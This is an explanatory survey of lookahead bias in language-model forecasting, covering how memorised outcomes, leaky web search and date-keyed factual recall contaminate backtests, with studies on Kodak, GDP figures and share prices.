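# Memorised outcomes in language models and forecasts of the past

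## Asking a language model to forecast the past

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it keeps much of their content in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in economics, finance and forecasting increasingly ask these models for predictions, and often test the predictions with a backtest. They pick events whose outcomes they already know, choose a date before those outcomes (the as-of date), and ask the model to forecast using only what people knew then. But the model's training text may have described the outcome, so an accurate answer may come from memory. Lookahead bias is error in a backtest that comes from information dated after the as-of date.

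On 28 July 2020, the camera company Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million loan from the US government to make pharmaceutical ingredients. Its share price tripled that day, and one headline read "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave a language model this headline and its date and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for Kodak's shares. The model answered "good" with a confidence of 1.0. The next day the shares rose by roughly another 318 percent, and Fortune (2020) reported a close above $33.

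The answer "good" is equally consistent with reasoning and recall. Llama-3.3-70B may have inferred that government money, a new line of business and a pandemic added up to good news, or it may have recalled the surge, since the press covered it heavily and the model's training text runs to December 2023.

The headline is weaker evidence about Wednesday than it seems. "Triples" refers to Tuesday's rise, as the chronology in Business Insider's *Kodak surges 1,900% in 2 days* (2020) shows, so the forecast concerns a share price that had already tripled. Also, the parties had signed only a "letter of interest" contemplating a loan, according to BCLP's *Troubles Mount for Embattled Eastman Kodak* (2020), a law firm's note. A careful analyst could have expected the price to fall back, so complete certainty looks a little suspicious. But language models are often overconfident about things they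 have never seen, so confidence alone doesn't prove that a model memorised the outcome.

A second prompt in Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) tests for memorisation more directly. The model receives only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". It assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Nothing in the prompt supports a forecast, so the model must have learned the association in training. This does not show that the model also used that association when it judged the headline.

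### Why anyone backtests

The clean way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but point out that it can take months or years. A backtest, which asks about events that have already happened, gives its result the same day, so a developer can compare several versions of a system or see at once how a new release performs.

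Live testing can be quick if the questions resolve soon. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, collected 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, all closing within 14 days, and could score 144 of them soon afterwards. But results on two-week questions don't show how a model would have done on a recession or a five-year investment. The batch also can't fairly test GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had resolved. Tao and colleagues therefore left it out of their ranking, and testing it fairly requires a new batch.

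One compromise is to test the model only on past events from after its training text ends, but this leaves far less data. Gao and colleagues had 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, inside Llama's training period, and 7,568 from 2024, outside it. The shortage is much worse for macroeconomic series, because GDP growth yields four observations a year. If a model's training text stops in December 2023, only eleven later quarters of US growth will have been published three years on. By then most users will have moved to a newer model, for which the count starts again near zero. Anyone who wants a financial crisis or a few recessions in the sample has to include data from the training period.

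### Three dates

Whether the answer to a question can leak into a model's forecast depends on the order of three dates. The forecaster may use only information available by the as-of date. The resolution date is when the outcome becomes known. The training cutoff is when the model's training text ends. The table uses the example of a model with a cutoff of December 2023.

| Order of the dates | Example | What the weights can hold |
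|---|---|---|
| As-of date, resolution, cutoff | As of 28 July 2020, will Kodak's shares rise on 29 July? | The outcome itself |
| As-of date, cutoff, resolution | As of June 2023, will a recession begin by the end of 2024? | Half a year of later news, but no outcome |
| Cutoff, as-of date, resolution | As of March 2024, will a central bank cut rates in April? | Nothing from after the as-of date |

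Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, count a question as open to leakage if it resolves between the as-of date and the cutoff, and as clean if it resolves after the cutoff. The recession question is clean by that rule. The rule is a bit lenient, because although the model cannot recall the answer, it may have been trained on six months of economic news that a forecaster in June 2023 did not have. In a strict backtest, the as-of date must also fall after the cutoff.

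Leakage does not require the benchmark question to appear anywhere in the training text. An ordinary news report of the outcome, written between the as-of date and the cutoff, is enough. Nor does every question that can leak actually do so. With the date-only prompt, Gao and colleagues measured how much probability Llama put on "up" or "down" together, instead of on "unknown". Their yearly averages for the dates of news headlines were 0.88 in 2020, 0.18 in 2022, 0.016 in 2023 and 0.000 in 2024. All of 2023 lies inside the training period, and yet the model almost always abstained. The measure records willingness to commit and not correctness, but it suggests that Kodak in 2020 is close to the worst case. (The cutoff that a developer publishes is itself only approximate, which is why Tao and colleagues go by a model's release date.)

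Much of the literature uses "post-cutoff" without specifying which cutoff, and an event can be post-cutoff in one sense but not in another. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-cutoff information" for anything that became public after the as-of date, when a forecasting question opened. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports observing no recall "post-cutoff", meaning after the end of the model's training text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) has a third usage, close to El Lahib's, in which a "prompted knowledge cutoff" is a date that the user writes into the prompt, telling the model to behave as if its knowledge stopped there.

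Kodak's Wednesday surge came after the cutoff in El Lahib's sense but before the cutoff in Lopez-Lira's. The two senses are easier to keep apart if "training cutoff" means the end of the training text and "later facts" means whatever became known after the as-of date. A model can have later facts in its weights only if they precede the training cutoff, as the surge does, and it may then recall them instead of forecasting.

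### What a backtest score contains

Forecasting studies usually score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

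Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to each of ten events and seven of them happen. The average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead remembers that two of the events did not happen and gives those zero, the average falls to (7 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.112. Remembering two outcomes almost halves the score without any change in the forecaster's judgement.

Gaps between real forecasters are much smaller than that. In the September 2026 batch, the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts, and the market prices scored 0.176. The best model was about 0.04 behind the market, so a fairly small share of memorised outcomes in a backtest could make a model look as accurate as the market.

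Zhang and Stadie attribute the score to skill, leakage and recency. Skill, which the evaluator wants to measure, is how well the model turns the available evidence into a probability. Leakage is the part of the score that comes from memorised facts from after the forecast date. Recency is legitimate knowledge that varies with a question's distance from the training cutoff. Suppose a model with a December 2023 cutoff forecasts two elections, one in November 2023 and one in November 2025. For the earlier election, it may have detailed knowledge of the candidates, parties and polls, all of it available to an honest forecaster at the time. For the later one, it may not know the candidates' names. It will probably do better on the earlier election even if its training text contained no report of the result.

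This undermines the most natural check, which is to compare scores before and after the training cutoff and attribute any drop to memory. Leakage stops at the cutoff, but the model's legitimate knowledge also starts to go out of date there, so either can cause a drop. Zhang and Stadie tried the comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern an auditor would normally take as a sign of contamination. Zhang and Stadie also prove formally that the three ingredients cannot be separated using forecasts and outcomes alone.

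### Leakage through the input and through the weights

Economists worried about lookahead long before language models existed. Ordinarily, it occurs when a forecast's input includes data from after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a regression that is meant to predict from third-quarter information but accidentally includes fourth-quarter figures. Correcting this is tedious but straightforward, since someone can check the date of every number and remove those that are too late.

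This problem is hard to remove from forecasting systems that search the web, because search engines' date filters do not work well enough. El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 41 percent of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One was a 2016 article on North Korean missiles that did so only through its list of related articles, which mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions from 2025, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at or stated the outcome (lower is better). Those questions came after the model's training cutoff, so the improvement came from the pages.

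Tao and colleagues found much the same with newer tools. After 60 of their questions had settled, they reran their searches with date filters on. Results from one search service, Exa, came close to stating the outcome for 92 percent of the questions, and the model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 on them. It scored 0.224 with results that another service, Tavily, had returned while the questions were still open.

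The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a question first asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the evaluator already has an answer in 2025, it must be no. A model that detects it is in a backtest can infer this without any information about the Queen's health.

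All of these leaks can in principle be found by inspection, but a model's weights offer nothing comparable to inspect. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, described early on how information about the future in the pretraining data leaks into an analysis that should use only the past. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this lookahead "in the function rather than the data". Their example is a newspaper article on housing from 2007, which would pass any date check. A model trained on text up to 2007 might classify the article as optimistic, while one whose training text includes the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, raise the same worry about central banks, since a model given a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 may already encode the fact that inflation rose in 2022.

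Tao and colleagues saved results from four search services every two days while their questions were open. This archive permanently excludes later documents, but a model trained after the questions resolved could still have memorised the outcomes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, treats memory in the pretrained model as part of data oversight, alongside the older question of whether an agent's inputs were available when it made its decision.

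Researchers disagree about how to handle a model that may have memorised the outcomes it is asked to forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that its forecasts inside the training period cannot be interpreted, because every output is consistent with both skill and recall. Zhang and Stadie answer that the bias can be measured, given one reliable point of comparison from outside the backtest, and then removed from the score. Others keep the trained model and try to stop it from using what it has memorised, for example by replacing company names with placeholders and paraphrasing the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines the drawbacks of this practice. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) represents a fourth position, that the dependable remedy is to train models only on text published up to a given date, so that there are no later facts for them to memorise.

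## How outcomes are stored in a model's weights

During training, a language model goes through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This happens billions or trillions of times. Nobody enters facts separately, so if a model has memorised that Kodak's shares rose on 29 July 2020, it is because that association made some sentences easier to predict.

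Suppose a newspaper wrote that on Wednesday, a day after Kodak announced a government loan, the company's shares soared. When training reaches "soared", it adjusts the weights to make that word more probable after words like the preceding ones, which mention Kodak, the loan and the day. A single adjustment is tiny, and later text may undo it, but many newspapers covered the surge, and their articles push the weights in roughly the same direction. A researcher who later gives the model a headline about the loan recreates much of that context, so words like "soared" and "up" become more probable.

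An outcome can leak even if the benchmark question was never in the training text. Zhang and Stadie describe events after the as-of date as a common cause of the answer and the articles in that text.

This only works if a model can recall what it memorised when the wording is new. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by training models on web text with added passages, including artificial biographies. In one version, the copies of each biography were paraphrases of one another. The models could still supply the personal details in response to new queries. When given only a person's name, the larger model even did better than one trained on identical copies, provided the biography had appeared many times.

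However, a model trained on paraphrases of exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could not answer the originals. The biographies are probably the closer analogy for a backtest, since the press describes an outcome in many different words and ties it to a named company or country. But the MMLU result means we can't assume that a model will recall an outcome when the question is worded differently from the training text.

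### Where the associations sit

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed reading the MLP as a memory made of keys and values. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes this, leaving out minor terms, as

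y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that represents the text at the current position, and the sum runs over the neurons in the layer. Each neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both learned in training. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the current text matches the key. The function σ converts this score into a weight, and the neuron adds its value, multiplied by that weight, to the output. In a simplified example, one neuron's key would match "Kodak, late July 2020" and its value would make "soared" more probable. A real association probably involves many neurons in several layers.

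*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) summarises experiments in which interventions on running models pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers as the main store of facts about a subject. In the usual account, a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" first adds attributes to its representation of "France", then carries the relation ("capital of") to the last position, and finally extracts the matching attribute there.

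The number of parameters is unlikely to be the main limit on how many outcomes a model can store. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* cites a construction that stores K facts, each with V possible answers, in a number of parameters proportional to K log V, which is the theoretical minimum. Recording whether each of 5,000 shares rose or fell on each trading day for 20 years would take about 25 million yes-or-no facts, and a fairly small model has 8 billion parameters. Trained models may be far less efficient than the construction, so this comparison shows only what could fit. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that replacing the MLP in a transformer could edit up to 10 percent of its facts almost perfectly, which suggests that the MLP is where the facts are stored.

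### How a date selects among stored facts

Many facts hold only for a time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019, and a model may have learned both. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) argued that ordinary training ignores when each statement was written, so it averages conflicting statements and leaves the model with low confidence in all of them.

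Their remedy was to put the year in front of every training example, as in "year: 2014". They trained two copies of the model T5 on the same news from 2010 to 2018, one with the prefix and one without, and tested both on TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change over time. Scored by word overlap with the right answer, the prefix raised performance modestly, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. The copy without dates often answered with the name that had been most prominent over the whole period, and it was relatively weak on facts that held for less than five years. A one-day move in a share price is a very short-lived fact, so whether a model retrieves it may depend heavily on the date in the prompt.

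Training still generally leaves out such prefixes, yet models can often match an answer to the year in a question. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched for the attention heads responsible, which are units that work in parallel within each attention layer. They found one or two heads per model that mattered for facts tied to a year but not for timeless ones. Switching these off lowered the average probability of the right answer to dated questions from 29.7 to 25.6 percent in Llama 2 and from 35.4 to 26.0 percent in Phi-3-mini, but changed performance on timeless facts by less than one point. Without the heads, Llama 2 often named a president from the wrong year. Most of the MLP layers took part in recalling both kinds of fact, which fits the idea that MLPs hold the facts and attention supplies the date.

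But these heads cannot be the whole mechanism, since the models kept most of their performance on dated questions without them. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found two routes by which the year affects the answer. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and blocked attention to the year from different positions and layers.

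One way the model recalls a player's team in a given year is by changing its representation of his name. In the early and middle layers, the representation of "Cristiano Ronaldo" takes in the year and shifts towards the team he played for at the time. Niwa and colleagues tested this by copying the model's internal state at the end of the name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another. His team in the copied year became more probable and his team in the stated year less probable, while the probabilities of his other teams barely changed. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the model retrieves something about this person in that year rather than simply adding the year to the name.

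The other route bypasses the name. From the middle layers on, the last position in the prompt takes in the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one team. The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and on most questions each route helps by itself. This may be why switching off one or two attention heads did limited damage in Park and colleagues' experiments.

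Niwa and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, with whole years from 2010 to 2020, and always with the year before the name. A backtest may give an exact day and put it after the company's name. The route through the name then cannot operate, because each position can draw only on earlier text. Still, the finding points to an awkward feature of backtests. The evaluator writes an as-of date to limit what the model may use, but inside the model the date also works as a search key for what happened around then. (Even an explicit instruction to disregard everything after a date failed for between a quarter and a third of the historical events that Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, put to Llama 3.3.)

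A prompt can also reveal its period without containing a number. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, replaced the MLPs of small models with wider approximations whose units are easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, some units responded to any year beginning with "20" and others to one particular year. Other units linked years to what was happening at the time. One of these responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic, another to the names of politicians and celebrities, and a third to stock-market terms. These descriptions come partly from automatic labels, and the pattern was much weaker in Llama 3.2 1B. If larger models have similar units, deleting "2020" from an article about lockdowns would leave much of the information about its date.

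### How many copies it takes

Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that memorisation grows with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training text, and prompt length. Arunkumar and colleagues describe this relation as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these factors increases memorisation by about the same amount.

Researchers who study finished models have trouble isolating the effect of repeated copies, because a sentence that appears often may also be easy to predict. Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to avoid this problem. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text alone, and the other on the same text with added passages, including questions and answers from standard tests. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16,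 64 or 256 times. The added passages made up less than 0.1% of the training text.

Zhang and Stadie re-analysed the published results for the pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They averaged accuracy across four question-answering tests, took the difference between the models, and subtracted the small difference on questions with no inserted copies.

| Copies inserted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
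|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | +0.011 | +0.075 | +0.207 | +0.380 | +0.403 |

Sixteen copies add about 21 correct answers per hundred questions. Going from 64 copies to 256 adds only two more, probably because few wrong answers are left to correct. Zhang and Stadie do not mark the gain from a single copy as distinguishable from zero. They later found the same rising pattern on real forecasting questions by comparing twin models, only one of which had trained on the outcomes.

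When the training text is smaller, even a single copy can raise accuracy, as Wei and colleagues found on three of their tests with the models trained on 100 billion tokens. They use the term dilution for the weaker effect that the same number of copies has in a larger corpus. This makes the curve hard to apply to commercial models. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models, which should weaken the effect of each copy. But large commercial models also have many more parameters, and in Hubble the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a passage.

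When the copies appear in training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained some of the smaller models with all the insertions in one quarter of the run. Models given them in the first quarter had not retained them by the end of training, while models given them in the last quarter retained more than models given them throughout. Hubble's training text was in random order, so this result doesn't mean that models forget older events. But if a developer ends training with recent news, the model might memorise recent outcomes unusually well.

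Recall of the biographies depended on prompt length. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus filled in a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the text, but did much worse if it contained only the name. A model may therefore fail a recall probe that supplies just a name or a date, yet retrieve the outcome when a backtest supplies a whole article. A model could also retain some details of a document and not others, such as a person's occupation but not their email address.

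Nobody controls how many copies of a real event's outcome are in the training data, but press coverage is a rough substitute for that number. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for closing share prices between 2014 and 2023 without giving it any other prices. Its average error was 3.2 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2 percent for the smallest. Heavier press coverage of large companies may explain part of the difference, but small companies' prices are probably also harder to guess. After the model's training cutoff, when it could not have memorised the prices, its errors were 27 percent for the largest companies and 98 percent for the smallest.

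### Exact values, directions and faint leans

A model can store an outcome with varying precision. It might have memorised that Kodak's shares rose by 318 percent, or only that they rose. Or it might be unable to recall the outcome but still put the chance of a rise at 65 percent, when a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome would have been 55 percent.

Models can memorise exact values. GPT-4o's answers for the US unemployment rate were off by 0.03 percentage points on average. Arunkumar and colleagues tested for coarser memory by giving models a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asking whether US growth had been above or below 2 percent. The score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so blind guessing gives 0.5. Models trained only on text from before the outcomes still scored up to 0.64, because their general expectations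 about dates and eras happened to match growth.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven modern models with a reader that always used a version trained on earlier text, and six of the seven did better. The modern models scored 0.70 to 0.82 on comparisons between the same quarter in different years, but only 0.53 to 0.62 on comparisons between quarters of the same year, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. These results are good evidence that the models have memorised which years were strong. The study could not establish whether they have memorised single quarters, since few years contain both strong and weak quarters. It also did not settle whether bigger models memorise more, because the modern models' lead over a small model that had also trained on the whole period was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

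For the faintest kind of memory, Zhang and Stadie use a simple formula. Let H be the forecast the model would have made honestly, Y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the strength of the memory, between 0 and 1. The actual forecast is then

P = (1 − w)H + wY

When the memory has strength w = 1, the model states the outcome. With a smaller w, its forecast moves only part of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, and because the Brier score squares errors, the score is multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, an honest forecast of 40 percent for an event that happened scores 0.36. A memory of strength 0.5 moves the forecast to 70 percent and lowers the score to 0.09, a reduction of 75 percent. Even a strength of 0.3 lowers the score by 51 percent.

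The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast closer to what happened, which won't be true in every case. A model trained on a week of excited coverage about a deal that later collapsed may overestimate the chance that the deal went through.

### Traces in embeddings

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also looked for memorised figures without asking a model any questions. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They embedded phrases that name a date and an economic series but stop just before the figure, such as the start of a sentence about the first estimate of US GDP growth for the last quarter of 2020. For each date, they fitted a regression on the previous five years of vectors and true figures, then used it to predict the next figure from its phrase's vector. If the vectors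 contained no useful information, the predictions should be no more accurate than the average of the previous five years' figures.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values. It includes two of the control tests, one with vectors of the date alone and one with the original vectors in random order.

| Series | Date and variable | Date only | Random order | Five-year average |
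|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.333 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.301 | 0.385 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| GDP growth | −0.114 | −0.124 | 0.001 | −0.074 |

For inflation and unemployment, the vectors did much better than the average, and several open embedding models gave similar results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the vectors associate dates with the economic conditions of the time, though not for every series.

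The "date only" column makes this less convincing, because vectors made from the date alone predict inflation almost as well as vectors made from text that mentions inflation. The embedding model may have memorised what the economy was like in each month, or neighbouring dates may simply have similar vectors, which would let the regression predict that next month will look like the last few. That kind of prediction works well for inflation and unemployment, which change slowly, and poorly for GDP growth, which varies more, and the table shows the same pattern. Putting the vectors in random order cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it destroys the sequence of dates along with any memory. A five-year average is also easy to beat for a slow-moving series, and last month's figure would have been a harder test.

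## The case that forecasts inside the training period cannot be interpreted

A researcher cannot tell from a model's forecast alone whether the model memorised the outcome exactly, roughly or not at all. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue more generally that if a model's training text covers the period of a backtest, researchers can learn nothing from its forecasts for that period about how well it can forecast. They support this with a proof, which would hold even if models memorised very little, and with evidence that one widely used model memorised a great deal.

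### The forecast wanted and the forecast observed

Suppose a researcher asks a question Q as of a date t. The model gives every possible answer y a score S, which depends on its weights, and returns the answer with the highest score. Write θ for the model's actual weights, which come from training on everything up to its cutoff. Write θₜ for the weights that the same training procedure would have produced from text available at t. Then:

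- forecast wanted: Y* = the answer y that maximises S(y; Q, θₜ)
- forecast observed: Y = the answer y that maximises S(y; Q, θ)

In the Kodak example, the desired forecast is the answer Llama would have given if its training text had ended on 28 July 2020, but nobody has trained that model. The two lines contain the same question and differ only in the model's weights.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds. In one, the Llama of July 2020 would have classified the headline as good news, just as the actual Llama did. In the other, it would have classified the headline as bad news, and the actual Llama answers "good" only because it memorised the surge. The researcher observes the same answer, "good", in both worlds. The same construction works for any pair of answers, so the observed forecast does not rule out any forecast the July 2020 model might have made. Econometricians call such a quantity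 "non-identified", meaning that more data of the same kind will not determine it.

Adding an instruction such as "use only data from before 2010" does not solve the problem, because a prompt does not change the model's weights. Trying many prompts or reading the model's full set of probabilities does not solve it either.

A bad forecast is no easier to interpret than a good one. The model may have made a real forecast and got it wrong, or it may have memorised what people expected at the time and reproduced their mistakes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also doubt studies that report biases in language models' forecasts of past events, since the model may have been imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

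### Tasks that hindsight changes

The problem arises only where later facts would change the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if the actual model and a model trained only on earlier text would give the same answer, and future-variant otherwise. Nobody can run the second model, so as a rule of thumb they suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next.

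Hindsight might change a judgement of the 2007 housing article's tone, but not a list of the banks it names. They therefore consider it safe to use a model on old text to extract names, dates and reported figures, count words or detect the language. They consider it unsafe to use one to judge sentiment, importance or similarity, or to forecast. Some tasks that look like extraction are less safe than they seem. For example, when a model lists the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 earnings call, what it counts as a risk may depend on what later went wrong.

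This extends the problem to the many studies that use language models only to classify old news. But the categories are rather coarse. The definition applies to individual questions, and many sentiment questions are not future-variant. For example, a report that profits fell by 40 percent is bad news at any training cutoff. Treating all sentiment analysis as contaminated is a precaution and doesn't follow from the definition.

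### What GPT-4o could recite

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o had memorised by giving it the name of a series and a date and asking for the figure. They compared its average errors for dates before and after October 2023, when its training text ends.

| Series | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.9% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.53% | 13.0% |
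| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

Someone who knew roughly where the S&P 500 stood each year could get fairly close to its level, so getting the direction of its daily moves right is a harder test. The model got the direction right on 81 percent of days before the cutoff and 46 percent after it.

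The model could also work out when news was published. Given about nine undated front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, it named the right month and year for 90 percent of days before the cutoff and the exact day for 47 percent. After the cutoff, these figures fell to 21 and 8 percent. Some of this is inference from well-known events rather than memory of the headlines. The distinction hardly matters for a backtest, because a model that can work out an article's date can retrieve what it memorised about the following weeks.

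The most quoted result comes from a test with a false cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in December 2010, asked for the first estimate of US GDP growth in each quarter, and checked whether its answer fell on the correct side of 2.5 percent. The answer was on the correct side for 97.6 percent of quarters up to the end of 2010 and 98.0 percent of later quarters. In the ordinary recall test, the figure was 40 percent for quarters after the model's real cutoff.

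The first two numbers leave little doubt that the model kept using what it had memorised, but the experiment tests obedience less well than it seems to. The false cutoff appeared only in the system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. That message also gave the current date as October 2023 and included an instruction to answer from recollection of facts, and the question was in the past tense, about what GDP growth "was". A model could easily treat this as a request for recall. When the user's message also included an instruction to use only knowledge up to 2010, the model refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 9 of the other 13. By the logic of the proof, those refusals don't show that the instruction worked either. The 40 percent figure is based on at most six quarters, so it is consistent with anything from poor guessing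 to moderate skill.

### Where recall is imprecise

Language models do not always recall past figures exactly. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s and told it to use everything it knew. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, in percentage points.

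| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's figures for unemployment and recent inflation were close to the actual values. Its GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarterly swings, and its figures for industrial production were less accurate still. Older figures may be scarcer in the training text, but the economy was also more volatile then, which would increase the errors of any forecaster working from a rough impression. GPT-4o's much smaller errors on GDP suggest that recall varies with the model and the prompt. They may also be smaller because Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the first published estimate. When Crane and colleagues did the same, the error for the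 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55.

Imprecise recall can still contaminate a backtest. Statistical agencies revise GDP after first publishing it, and Crane and colleagues found that the model mixed the versions. When they asked for the first estimate, the model's answers best matched a weighted average of about two-thirds the first estimate and one-third the revised figure, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

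The model also made mistakes about which figures had been published by a given day. For 13 monthly indicators and every day of a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it ten times for the latest month with published data. On 20.2 percent of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure was still unpublished. The model more often made the opposite mistake, naming an earlier month when a newer figure was available.

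These errors may partly offset each other. The model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 1995 to 2019 were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists, and often somewhat better. Crane and colleagues think that knowledge of later facts may have improved the forecasts while patchy memory of earlier facts made them worse. If so, a plausible score does not show that the backtest was unaffected by what the model remembered.

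### Why a failed recall probe proves little

Recall probes set only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. Reciting an outcome shows that the model has memorised it, but a model that fails to recite it might have succeeded with a different prompt.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues illustrate this with share prices. When asked for Apple's month-end price, GPT-4o was off by 36 percent on average, but by only 6 percent when the prompt included the two previous months' prices. The researchers take this as a sign that context brings out memory, but it is poor evidence because a model that repeats last month's price will also be close. The share of cases in which GPT-4o got the direction of the price change right also rose, from 73 to 84 percent. But in their broader sample of companies, adding earlier prices raised that share to between 72 and 76 percent even after the training cutoff, when the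 model had nothing to recall.

In a better example, they gave GPT-4o the last two closing values of the S&P 500 and asked for the next day's. When asked what the closing value was, the model got the direction right on 81 percent of days before the cutoff. When asked to "forecast" the value, it got the direction right on 49 percent. A researcher who had used only the second prompt would have concluded that the model had memorised nothing. The result also complicates Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument, since it shows that a model can memorise an outcome without forecasting it any better.

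Many probes rely on the model to report its own memory. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) prompts the model to report whether it recognises an event from a prediction market and, if it does, to give details it could know only from memory, such as the final score. A correct score is convincing evidence that the model remembers the event. But if training has only made the model slightly favour the actual outcome, it has no details to give, and the probe will miss the effect.

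*EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of questions about cause and effect drawn from economics papers, tested whether 19 models could name the paper behind each of 68 questions. Commercial models gave the title, an author and the journal correctly for 22.7 percent of them, and open models for 0.6 percent. Naming the paper was not reliably associated with answering the question correctly, but *EconCausal* notes that a model may remember a finding without remembering its source. Evaluators therefore can't discard the questions whose source a model recognises and assume that it hasn't memorised the findings behind the rest.

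### Forgetting and small samples

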